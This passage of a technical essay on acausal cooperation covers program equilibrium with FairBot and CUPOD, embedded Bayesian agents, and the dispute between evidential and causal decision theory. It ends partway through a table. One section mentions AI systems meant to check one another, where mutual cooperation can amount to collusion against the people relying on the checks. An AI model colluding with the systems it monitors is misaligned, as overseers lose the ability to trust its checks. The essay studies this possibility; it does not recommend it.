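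These results are encouraging, but they cover only programs that researchers designed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has turned "robust" into a formal solution concept. It isn't clear, for instance, how a robust program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Proofs that lead to defection

Even specialists find the proof-based programs' behavior hard to predict. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a FairBot with a limited search would do against a copy of itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

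Critch and colleagues also studied CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which is FairBot with the two actions exchanged. Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with defection in place of cooperation. If there is a proof that both defect, then both defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The result depends on which action a program takes when it finds a proof, not on which outcome has the higher payoffs. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions. Two organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other might begin to defect once each can see how the other works.

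They conjectured, but could not prove, that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a proof system in which exchanging the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. CUPOD is FairBot with the labels exchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and exploit CUPOD, which itself never exploits any program.

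Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and found a mistake in one of Critch and colleagues' examples. It concerned DIMCID, a program meant to guard against exploitation by defecting if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Critch and colleagues said that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot. But CooperateBot never defects, so the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true only if DIMCID defects. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so DIMCID defects and exploits CooperateBot.

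In these proofs, "If I cooperate, it defects" means only that the two programs don't both cooperate, not that cooperating would lead the other program to defect. The statement is therefore true of any program that won't cooperate, whatever the other program would have done if it had. CIMCIC's condition has the same limitation, so neither program compares cooperating with defecting in the way that the conditional difference does.

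### Reading only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that know less about each other. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where mutual cooperation may mean collusion against the people who rely on the checks.

They prove that information about an opponent's program doesn't help if it reveals nothing about how the program will act. Suppose a player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player likes. Then, if players don't randomise over programs, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game in which players don't randomise. In the running example, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Even detailed knowledge of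 the other program's style or origin doesn't change this if a program with the same style and origin could defect.

The experiments used eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and −1 to a lone cooperator. In this game, cooperation requires only a conditional difference above 1/3. With full transparency, every equilibrium gave full cooperation or full defection, except one that gave mutual cooperation with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population that started from a random mix of programs ended in full cooperation.

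Next, they varied how much each program's information reduced its uncertainty about the opponent's identity. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning the minimum probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 14%, or 7% if the information came from the programs' text, while for programs that required certainty it was 100%.

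How sharp these thresholds are depends partly on the set-up. A few outcomes between the eight programs depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

### How reading code differs from acausal cooperation

Cooperation in a program game has an ordinary causal explanation, as it did for the policies that respond to a measured difference. A player that submits a different text changes what the other program reads and therefore what it does. If the opponent has submitted FairBot, a causal decision theorist can calculate that submitting FairBot gives 2 and submitting DefectBot gives 1. Program equilibrium still looks like a formal version of superrationality, and Barasz and colleagues present their results partly that way.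 They also say that alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired the work.

Exchanging program texts also removes the uncertainty about off-path beliefs that Spohn's definition left open. In a program game, the other program's code determines how it would respond to a defecting program. A player who knows that code may be able to discover the response by running the code on a defecting program.

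As before, the causal explanation covers the choice of a program, not a choice that the program makes later. A CDT agent that had exchanged texts with a FairBot and could still choose either action would defect. FairBot would therefore not have cooperated with this agent, because it could not have proved that the agent would cooperate. The programs in these equilibria have no such choice. They follow fixed rules and, as Filan points out about the copy-only program, don't calculate expected payoffs.

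Acausal cooperation is supposed to work between agents that can't inspect each other. If neither program receives any information about the other, changing one program doesn't affect what the other does, and the program game reduces to the original dilemma. Each agent might still guess the other's code and try to prove something about it, but the proof would be only as reliable as the guess, and changing one agent's actual code would not change the other's guess. A causal decision theorist would therefore defect again, and an agent that cooperates would need some other reason to treat its decision as linked to the other's.

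## Agents that predict their own behaviour

Agents that can't read each other's code may also be unsure what kind of agent they are. If an agent thinks that it and its partner are probably of the same kind, its own choice is evidence about both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical theory on this idea. The paper calls its agents embedded because they treat themselves as part of the world they predict, so they predict their own actions along with everything else.

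### Beliefs about whole universes

A standard learning agent has hypotheses about its environment, which includes any other agents. It updates these hypotheses on what it observes, but doesn't treat its own actions as evidence. An embedded Bayesian agent instead has hypotheses about entire universes. Each universe specifies the agent's policy π, which is how the agent acts after any history, and its environment ν, which is how everything else responds. The agent gives each universe a prior probability, then updates by Bayes' rule on both its actions and its observations.

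If a standard agent has beliefs about its own policy at all, they are independent of its beliefs about its surroundings:

w(π, ν) = w(π) × w(ν)

Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs decoupled and all others coupled. They prove that an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs acts exactly like a standard agent, so any difference in how embedded and standard agents act comes entirely from coupled beliefs.

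One of their examples, applied to the running example, shows how this works. Suppose a player thinks it is equally likely to be in a universe where each player cooperates 90% of the time or one where each cooperates 10% of the time. The two choices are independent within each universe, but a player that cooperates is probably in the first, so it should expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the probability is 0.18. The conditional difference is 0.64, and cooperating is worth 1.64 against 1.36 for defecting. A standard agent with the same two hypotheses about the other player would put the chance of the other cooperating at 0.5 whatever it did itself, so it would defect.

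The link in this example comes only from the player's uncertainty about which universe it is in. If the player became 99% sure it was in the first universe, the conditional difference would fall to about 0.07 and the player would defect.

Embedded agents value each action conditional on performing it, so they follow EDT. A CDT agent with the same beliefs about universes would keep their probabilities at one half each while comparing actions, so defecting would score exactly 1 higher, as usual. Meulemans and colleagues give two practical reasons for choosing EDT. It allows new ways to cooperate, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions from outside. They also argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is a process inside the universe, so treating its choice as an outside intervention discards evidence. The theory explains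 where a conditional difference could come from, but it doesn't help settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

An embedded agent avoids the mathematically impossible suppositions that are a problem for FDT, because it isn't certain which program it is running. When it considers an action, it uses only ordinary conditional probability to shift its belief towards universes in which it runs a program that takes that action.

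### Subjective and common equilibria

A subjective embedded equilibrium consists of a policy and a set of beliefs for each player that meet two conditions:

1. Each player's policy has the highest expected payoff according to its own beliefs, with its own actions treated as evidence.
2. Each player's beliefs give every possible course of play the probability that the players' actual policies give it.

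The second condition does not cover what would happen after an action that a player never takes. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit to cover this case, much as Spohn did, so a player that is certain of mutual cooperation can still believe that its partner would defect if the player itself defected. If both players believe this, mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one if both players believe that the other would defect regardless.

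These are the only two equilibria in a single round of the running example, whereas Spohn's definition allows every rate of cooperation between 0 and 1. Because the players' actual policies operate separately, a player that sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected would correctly believe that its choice was unrelated to its partner's, and it would do better by always defecting. It is also not an equilibrium for one player to cooperate while the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Spohn's other equilibria return if the players receive correlated private signals before they act, since Meulemans and colleagues prove that every dependency equilibrium corresponds to an embedded equilibrium with such signals. Without these signals, cooperation in a single round always depends on beliefs about defection, which neither player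 chooses.

Players in a subjective equilibrium can disagree about what a deviation would imply. The embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by giving them all the same answer. It uses a probability distribution q over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. The relation might come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from a designer who makes a program play against itself. The players all know q and each other's policies. To evaluate an action that it sometimes takes, a player uses the true probabilities. For an action that it never takes, it uses q:

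belief after action *a* = true probability given *a*, if the player ever does *a*

belief after action *a* = q(· | *a*), otherwise

The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is a best response to these beliefs and q counts the actual universe as possible. In the running example, mutual cooperation qualifies when q gives the other player at most a 1/2 chance of cooperating if the first defects. Mutual defection qualifies when q gives the other at most a 1/2 chance of cooperating if the first cooperates. The result therefore depends heavily on q:

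| Chance under q that other cooperates if player cooperates | Chance under q that other cooperates if player defects | Embedded equilibria in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

In the middle row, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the two choices are independent under q. A cooperator that considers defecting concludes that it can't be in the actual universe, where it always cooperates, so it falls back on q, under which most players defect. The distribution q was meant to describe how agents are related, but it also includes a general expectation about how agents behave, and that expectation can support cooperation or prevent any equilibrium from existing.

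Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some q, namely one under which the other players don't change their play when one player deviates. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium can produce. By contrast, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that when standard agents play a repeated game in which everyone sees all the moves, any subjective equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

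### What learning guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer also showed that standard Bayesian agents learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if their priors don't rule out the truth. Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart for embedded agents. It applies to a game that the agents repeat without end, in which they see all past moves and know their own payoffs, and it has three further conditions:

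- Each agent's prior has a grain of truth, so it gives positive probability to the universe that the agent is actually in.
- Each agent's beliefs contain a "grain of uncertainty", so they give positive probability to every possible history and every next action.
- Each agent always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

For any ε above zero, there is then a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. In such an equilibrium, each agent's choices are exactly optimal given its beliefs, and the probability it assigns to any future event is off by at most ε. The proof relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which shows that a Bayesian whose prior includes the truth eventually predicts the future almost as well as someone who knows the truth. The grain of truth is hard to secure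 here because the universe each agent is predicting contains other agents that are predicting that agent. One way to secure it is a construction called a reflective oracle.

If all the agents also share the same beliefs about universes, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Neither theorem guarantees cooperation, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection are consistent with both. Which one the agents reach depends on their priors.

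The guarantee is weaker when agents see only part of what happens or have to learn their payoffs. They then converge to a subjective equilibrium with correlated private information. The underlying concept excludes almost nothing, since Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. A lone cooperator that gets 0 in every round could go on cooperating because it wrongly believes that defecting would get it no more, and it would never find out.

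Standard agents can also cooperate in this wider setting. If a standard agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves, it will cooperate under the same condition as an embedded agent that suspects its partner is a copy of itself. However, the standard agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes its partner to cooperate.

The agents discussed so far plan perfectly over an unlimited future. They don't need to predict their own later actions when planning, because they work out the best ones directly. Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that plan only a few steps ahead and rely on self-prediction for the rest. These agents gradually learn to predict their own planning, which can in effect extend how far ahead they look. But if the number of steps is fixed, they can settle permanently on behaviour that is worse than the best response, even when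 their prior has a grain of truth. They avoid this if the number of steps grows without limit over time.

### Learning that the partner is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues have two embedded agents play the running example repeatedly to show how the prior determines the outcome. The agents put no weight on future payoffs, so they have no reason to cooperate to avoid retaliation or earn a reputation. They treat each round as a single game, but they learn from earlier rounds.

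Each agent's prior assigns probability α to the other agent having exactly the same policy as it does, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic policies. The two agents are in fact identical, with the same prior and the same rule for breaking ties, so they always make the same move. They don't know this at the start.

Let m(k) be the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, an agent compares how well each part of its prior accounts for what it has seen. If the agents are copies, only one policy had to defect k times, which has probability m(k). If they are independent, two policies had to do so, which has probability m(k)². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other is a copy is now:

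αm(k) / (αm(k) + (1 − α)m(k)²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m(k))

This probability is also the conditional difference, as it was for the partner that ran the same function with probability s. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff once it passes 1/2, which happens when:

α > m(k) / (1 + m(k))

Suppose, for example, that m(k) = 0.1 + 0.9/2^k. Then one policy in ten always defects against a defector, and the chance that one of the other policies has defected in every round so far halves with each round.

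| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m(k) | α needed to cooperate | Probability of a copy if α = 0.2 | Probability of a copy if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.355 | 0.313 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.245 | 0.435 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.175 | 0.541 | 0.199 |
| No limit | 0.1 | 0.091 | Not reached | 0.345 |

With α = 0.2, the agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. The mutual defections lead them to cooperate because each matching move raises the probability they assign to being copies. They never stop cooperating, since every further match raises that probability or leaves it unchanged.

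With α = 0.05, the agents defect forever. No number of defections can rule out that they are two separate policies that always defect against defectors, and the probability that they are copies never rises above 0.345. Yet these agents are exactly as similar to each other as the pair that cooperates. Both outcomes are approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and the two cases differ only in the value of α.

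The example also depends on the agents having nearly the same α. Suppose two agents are identical except that one has α = 0.2 and the other α = 0.25. After two defections, an agent cooperates only if its α exceeds 0.245, so in the third round the second agent cooperates and gets 0, while the first defects and gets 3. Exact copies would have acted the same way after the same history, so both agents conclude that they are not copies and defect from then on, even though they reasoned in the same way and each would have cooperated with an exact copy. A prior that allowed for near copies might prevent this, but the one used here includes only exact copies and independent draws.

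### Simplicity as a reason to expect similar agents

Because so much depends on the prior, the choice of prior needs a justification. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. They use Ray Solomonoff's version, in which a hypothesis has prior weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A program can describe a universe with two identical agents by describing one agent and adding that there are two. Describing a universe with two different agents of similar complexity takes roughly twice as many bits. They conclude that a preference for simplicity supports a large α, and therefore cooperation between identical agents.

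The comparison of lengths is correct, but it doesn't support a large α. Suppose each policy takes 100 bits to describe and so has a weight of 2^(−100) in the pool. With α = 0.05, a universe with two copies of one such policy has about the weight of a 104-bit description, and a universe with two particular different policies has about the weight of a 200-bit one. The description of the universe with copies is about half as long, yet the agents in the illustration defect forever at this α. Any one pair of different policies is very improbable, but there are an enormous number of such pairs, and the agent's decision depends on their total weight.

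The number of extra bits needed to specify that the second agent is the same as the first roughly determines α. If this takes three bits, α is about 0.125 and the agents in the illustration eventually cooperate, but if it takes four, α is about 0.063 and they never do. The number of bits depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, a choice that Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. A simplicity prior also works against cooperation because it gives a lot of weight to always defecting, which is one of the simplest policies. This raises m(k) and with it the α that the agents need, although an α above 1/2 is always enough.

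Their formal result avoids the dependence on language, but it shows something weaker. They measure the functional similarity between a policy and an environment by how much more probable the pair is than it would be if the two were independent:

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

In the copy example with α = 0.2, if a policy has a prior probability of 1%, two copies of it are about 21 times as probable as they would be under independence. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior is coupled whatever the programming language, and that S, the similarity between a policy and an environment, has no upper limit. They prove the second result by constructing a policy and an environment whose complex programs share most of their code. They extend the proof to policies and environments built from common templates, provided that one can work out the shared parts from the finished programs'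 behaviour.

This shows that an agent with such a prior can't treat itself as unrelated to everything else. It doesn't show that the agent's partner in a given game is similar to it, or that the conditional difference is above 1/2. S measures something different from the conditional difference, and in the copy example it is already large before the first round, when the conditional difference is only 0.2. Meulemans and colleagues also note that beliefs could couple a policy to an environment that doesn't resemble it, and that a strongly coupled prior sometimes gives exactly the same predictions as a decoupled one.

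Another argument for coupled beliefs is that they give better predictions. A coupled prior predicts at least as well as its decoupled counterpart on average, if each possible universe is weighted by the probability the coupled prior gives it. But in a universe where the agents are less alike than the prior suggests, the coupled agent may learn more slowly.

The case for a high α is stronger when it comes from facts about particular agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AI agents often share a base model, much as relatives share genes, and that separate agents can arrive at the same solution to a common problem. An agent that knows it shares a model with its partner has evidence for what they describe as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations", and doesn't have to rely on program length. It still has to judge whether the shared model makes both agents choose alike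 in the game they are playing.

### Applying the theory to foundation models

The ideal agents in this theory can't run on any computer. But like them, existing foundation models (large models trained on broad data) can predict a single sequence that contains both their own actions and their observations. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) therefore use the embedded Bayesian agent to explain how agents built on these models behave. They developed this explanation after finding that such agents, when planning optimally, settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas.

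They call the mechanism similarity inference. The agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar to it, and treats its own deliberation as evidence of what a similar partner will decide. The copy example contains both steps in a simple form. The agent doesn't need to be told how similar its partner is, whereas Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibrium takes the degree of similarity as given.

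The new paper also proposes the embedded equilibrium as a replacement for the Nash equilibrium in a game theory of modern AI agents. But predicting behaviour with it requires knowing q, because the same game can have a cooperative equilibrium, an uncooperative one, both or neither, depending on q. If, under q, the other agents carry on as before after a deviation, mutual defection is an equilibrium, as in standard game theory.

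Cooperation alone would be weak evidence for similarity inference, because models trained on human writing might cooperate because they have learned a sense of fairness or expect retaliation. A more specific test is whether an agent's prediction of its partner's move changes with the move the agent is considering, and whether it changes more when the partner has behaved like the agent in the past. In the running example, the predicted probability would have to change by more than 1/2 to make cooperation worthwhile.

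## Whether the link survives knowing one's own choice

If an agent is certain it won't perform an act, the conditional probability that evidential decision theory (EDT) needs to evaluate that act is zero divided by zero. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, noted that only the chosen act still has a well-defined value at the moment of choice. Settled mutual cooperation therefore depends on an off-path belief, a belief about what would follow an action the agent is sure it won't take.

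### The same play with opposite advice

Two hypothetical pairs of agents play the running example many times, with each round counting as a separate game. In the first pair, the agents defect together about once in a million rounds and cooperate otherwise. In the second pair, each agent defects alone about once in a million rounds. An observer watching either pair for a thousand rounds will almost certainly see only cooperation.

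The two pairs should still act differently. In the first pair, a defector always meets a defector, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. In the second, a defector always meets a cooperator, so cooperating is worth almost exactly 2 and defecting is worth 3. If the partner matches a share m of an agent's defections, defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better only when m exceeds 1/2. A long record of cooperation provides almost no evidence about m.

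The belief that supports cooperation can be about which equilibrium the players are in, rather than how similar they are. To prove that mutual cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium, Spohn mixes it with a vanishing chance that the players are in the ordinary Nash equilibrium. A player who considers defecting then infers that it must be in the Nash equilibrium, where the other player defects too. The players' choices are independent there, and defecting is only evidence of which equilibrium they are in.

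An agent could also lose such a belief without observing anything new, perhaps because an argument for causal decision theory (CDT) convinced it. If its partner is an exact copy with the same inputs, both change their minds together and get 1 each, which confirms the belief they have just given up. If the partner is only similar, the first agent to change its mind may get 3, which confirms its doubts.

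### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists argue that the link disappears even before the agent is certain of its choice. Their argument extends the tickle defence, in which someone who notices a craving learns nothing more about their genes by giving in to it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how the philosopher Ellery Eells generalised it. Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle, therefore already has all the evidence that its act could provide. If T stands for this self-knowledge:

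P(other cooperates | agent cooperates, T) = P(other cooperates | agent defects, T)

The conditional difference is then zero, and EDT favours defection by 1, as CDT does.

The earlier example with two possible universes works this way. An agent that couldn't tell whether both players cooperate 90% of the time or 10% of the time had a conditional difference of 0.64. If it learns by introspection that it cooperates 90% of the time, it expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 2.8.

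Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, made a similar point about Hofstadter's superrational players. In Jeffrey's chapter *Decision*, a prisoner called Alma thinks that she and her partner Boris reason alike. As she deliberates, she learns about their shared trait. The probability that Boris confesses given this trait stays fixed, but the probability that he confesses given that she does can change, and Hofstadter's argument depends on the second probability staying fixed. Jeffrey thought that Alma was only finding out what her character had already settled, not really making a decision, and he didn't conclude that she should confess.

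### Deliberation that stalls

Skyrms objected that an agent following EDT may never reach the state of self-knowledge that Eells described. In his model, as Huttegger presents it, the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected value. The correlation between its act and the state of the world is strongest when the agent is undecided, and weakens as the agent approaches certainty about what it will do.

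In the running example, let c be the agent's probability that it will cooperate, and suppose the conditional difference is 4c(1 − c). At c = 1/2 the difference is 1, so cooperation looks better and c rises. When c reaches about 0.85, the difference has fallen to 1/2 and the two acts are equally good. If c rose further, defection would look better and c would fall back. The agent therefore stays about 85% confident it will cooperate, and the link never disappears. Only an agent that starts with c below about 0.15 becomes certain it will defect.

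Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop thinking just because its options are tied. As long as its act and the state are correlated, it may have more to learn about its own motives. In his model, it keeps learning until the correlation is gone, and then takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same process would lead to defection here. This result assumes, however, that the agent can discover everything behind the correlation by examining itself. Huttegger also accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective.

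### When the agents share their deliberation

Exact copies are a harder case for the tickle defence. A copy may know all its beliefs and desires and still not know what it will conclude from them, just as a pupil can know both numbers in a long division without knowing the answer. Given the same motives, its partner will reach the same conclusion, so the conditional difference is still 1. If the copy works out its conclusion early, the difference becomes undefined rather than zero, because one of the two acts now has probability zero.

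Jeffrey considered a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect correlation that lasts throughout deliberation. He agreed that taking one box would then be preferable up to the moment of decision, but found the premise "very hard to swallow as a real possibility." The premise is much easier to accept when the agents are two copies of a deterministic program.

A theorem by Skyrms supports this reply. It shows that no coherent model of deliberation in which beliefs change continuously makes EDT and CDT agree from every starting point. His example was a "nice demon" that always predicts the agent's act and rewards it for acting as predicted, but the same reasoning applies to copies. An agent certain that its partner will match it assigns zero probability to a mismatch. If deliberation could raise that probability, a bettor could buy a bet on a mismatch from the agent for nothing and later sell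 it back at a profit. A coherent agent therefore keeps valuing cooperation at 2 and defection at 1 until it decides. Once it has decided to cooperate, CDT still values defection at 3. Skyrms allowed that a defender of Eells might rule out such extreme starting beliefs, but an agent that knows it is playing its own copy seems justified in holding them.

The tickle defence is therefore most convincing when agents are alike because they have similar inclinations that each can discover in itself, and least convincing when they run the same reasoning and neither can predict the result.

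### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed ratifiability in 1983 to make EDT give the causal answer in problems like Newcomb's. Roughly, a ratifiable act is one that still looks best once the agent has decided on it. Skyrms gives a precise version. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)

Here U(B | A) is the causal expected value of doing B, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have after learning that it was going to do A.

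In the running example, let a be the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent does, and b the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. Then:

| Decision | Value of cooperating, given the decision | Value of defecting, given the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2a | 2a + 1 |
| Defect | 2b | 2b + 1 |

Defection is ratifiable and cooperation is not, whatever the values of a and b. This holds even for exact copies, where a is 1 and b is 0. Once a copy has decided to cooperate, it is confident that its partner will cooperate too, so it expects a payoff of 3 from defecting.

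Self-knowledge strengthens this result. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows it will maximize causal expected value and knows how it will break ties, the agent is certain in advance that it will choose a ratifiable act. In the running example, such an agent is sure from the start that it will defect, so it never has a conditional difference to consider. Skyrms also shows that players are in a Nash equilibrium if they have this kind of knowledge about one another, share a set of probabilities and know their own acts in advance.

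But ratifiability gives an evidential theorist little independent reason to defect. The test requires a value for defecting after the agent has decided to cooperate, a value that EDT leaves undefined. The test supplies one by assuming the partner would keep cooperating, as in the second pair of agents above. Someone who thinks the partner would defect too will reject that assumption.

Jeffrey's original wording also has a problem that Skyrms's version avoids. Bas van Fraassen imagined cloned prisoners who may fail to carry out their decisions. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes each prisoner's tendency to slip as highly correlated with the other's, though neither causes the other. The slips don't come from the prisoners' beliefs and desires, so introspection can't remove the correlation.

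Suppose that both clones have decided to defect and that any slip affects both, so that if one ends up cooperating, the other does too. Conditional on the decision to defect, cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so on an evidential reading of ratifiability, defection is not ratifiable and cooperation is. Jeffrey later wrote that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases." The example is also a problem for the tickle defence, but it gives acausal cooperators only limited help, because a correlation between two agents' slips isn't evidence that their decisions are correlated.

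### Proofs about actions not taken

Agents that reason by proof can reach absurd conclusions about an act they don't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice pays. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

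The argument uses Löb's theorem again. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever it concludes.
3. The agent's axioms can therefore establish that if S has a proof, S is true.
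4. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof, so the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. S is true as a statement of logic, but the agent wrongly treats it as a fact about what would have happened if it had taken the $10. Thinking longer doesn't correct the error, because the agent's choice keeps S true.

The same problem can arise between two copies in the running example. Suppose each copy defects if it proves that defecting yields more than cooperating, and cooperates otherwise. Consider the statement "if I defect I get 1, and if I cooperate I get 0." If it has a proof, both copies find the proof and defect. The statement is then true, since each copy gets 1 and the second half is true because neither cooperates. By Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, so both copies defect, although each would have received 2 if both had cooperated.

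An agent can avoid some spurious proofs by acting on the shortest proof it finds. In this simple problem, such an agent takes the $10, since it is easy to prove that taking $10 pays $10. But if the surroundings are harder to analyse, the shortest proof may itself be spurious. Functional decision theory avoids this kind of deduction by setting the procedure's output directly, provided that its graph is accurate.

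Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposed a principle of acyclicity, by analogy with the logic of truth, that blocks paradoxical self-referring reasoning by a rational agent. A very broad ban of this sort would hinder acausal cooperation, which requires an agent to reason from its own choice to its partner's.

### Small random errors

The simplest way to give every act a positive probability is to suppose that agents sometimes make mistakes. Every conditional probability then has a value, but that value describes what happens after a mistake. As with the two pairs above, mutual cooperation is stable if the copies err together but not if they err independently, so the modeler still has to specify which kind of error is relevant.

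Even when an agent has a clear expectation about an action it won't take, that expectation may describe the wrong event. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous only because it assumes it would be malfunctioning if it did. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still rely on a spurious proof within that 95%.

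Agents could instead experiment by deliberately departing from their usual action in a small share of rounds. Suppose that two copies normally cooperate, and each independently defects in 1% of rounds. An experimenting copy meets a cooperator 99% of the time, so it learns that defecting yields 2.98 on average and cooperating yields 1.98. If both copies act on this lesson and defect in 99% of rounds, defecting yields only 1.02 on average. If they had drawn their experiments from a shared random source, they would always have defected together and learned that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2.

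Both sets of results are accurate, but neither directly shows what happens when an agent's ordinary reasoning leads it to defect. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A single theft, committed as a random experiment, might benefit the applicant, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

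Agents may also have too little reason to experiment. Meulemans and colleagues note that Bayesian agents with broad priors sometimes try an action because the information could be valuable, but often not when they firmly believe that deviating would be disastrous. An agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to give up reward for such information.

### A supplied dependency distribution

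Embedded equilibrium fills the gap with a supplied distribution q, which the agent uses for any action it never takes. This works well when someone has a sound basis for q. For example, a researcher who makes two agents share all their parameters can exclude every universe in which they have different policies. An agent that considers defecting should then expect its partner to have the defecting policy too. The repair assumes, without testing, that q is common knowledge and that any deviation would preserve the relationship q describes. Agents with a mistaken q could cooperate indefinitely without observing anything that contradicts it.

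### Uncertainty about one's own algorithm

An agent that doesn't know which program it is running can use ordinary conditional probability without needing errors or a separate q. In the example with two universes, this stops working as the agent becomes confident that it will cooperate, because each agent can defect by chance while its partner cooperates.

In the earlier example of agents that might be copies, by contrast, the conditional difference doesn't fall as the agents go on cooperating, even as each becomes almost certain of its next move. A defection would be equally surprising whether the partner is a copy or an independent draw, so it wouldn't change the odds that the partner is a copy.

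This repair justifies the off-path belief better than the other two, because the agent derives that belief from its prior and the record of play. It still assumes that the agent treats exact copies as a serious possibility and keeps some doubt about its own policy. Standard probability theory rules out that doubt once an agent knows its own source code and the input it will receive. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what the code will output. A deterministic agent would then know its choice before making it, and the conditional probability it needs would again be zero divided by zero.

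## Whether cooperators can be exploited, imitated or redesigned

Two agents may have good reason to believe that their choices are linked and still lose by cooperating, because new kinds of agent can appear or a designer can replace one of the pair. To call their cooperation stable can mean that it passes any of three tests:

- Deviation test: no agent gains by changing its own action.
- Population test: no rare variant does well enough to spread among the existing agents.
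- Designer test: nobody who deploys an agent gains by replacing it with a different one.

For mutual cooperation in the running example, when agents meet at random, the results are:

| Basis for cooperation | Deviation test | Population test | Designer test |
|---|---|---|---|
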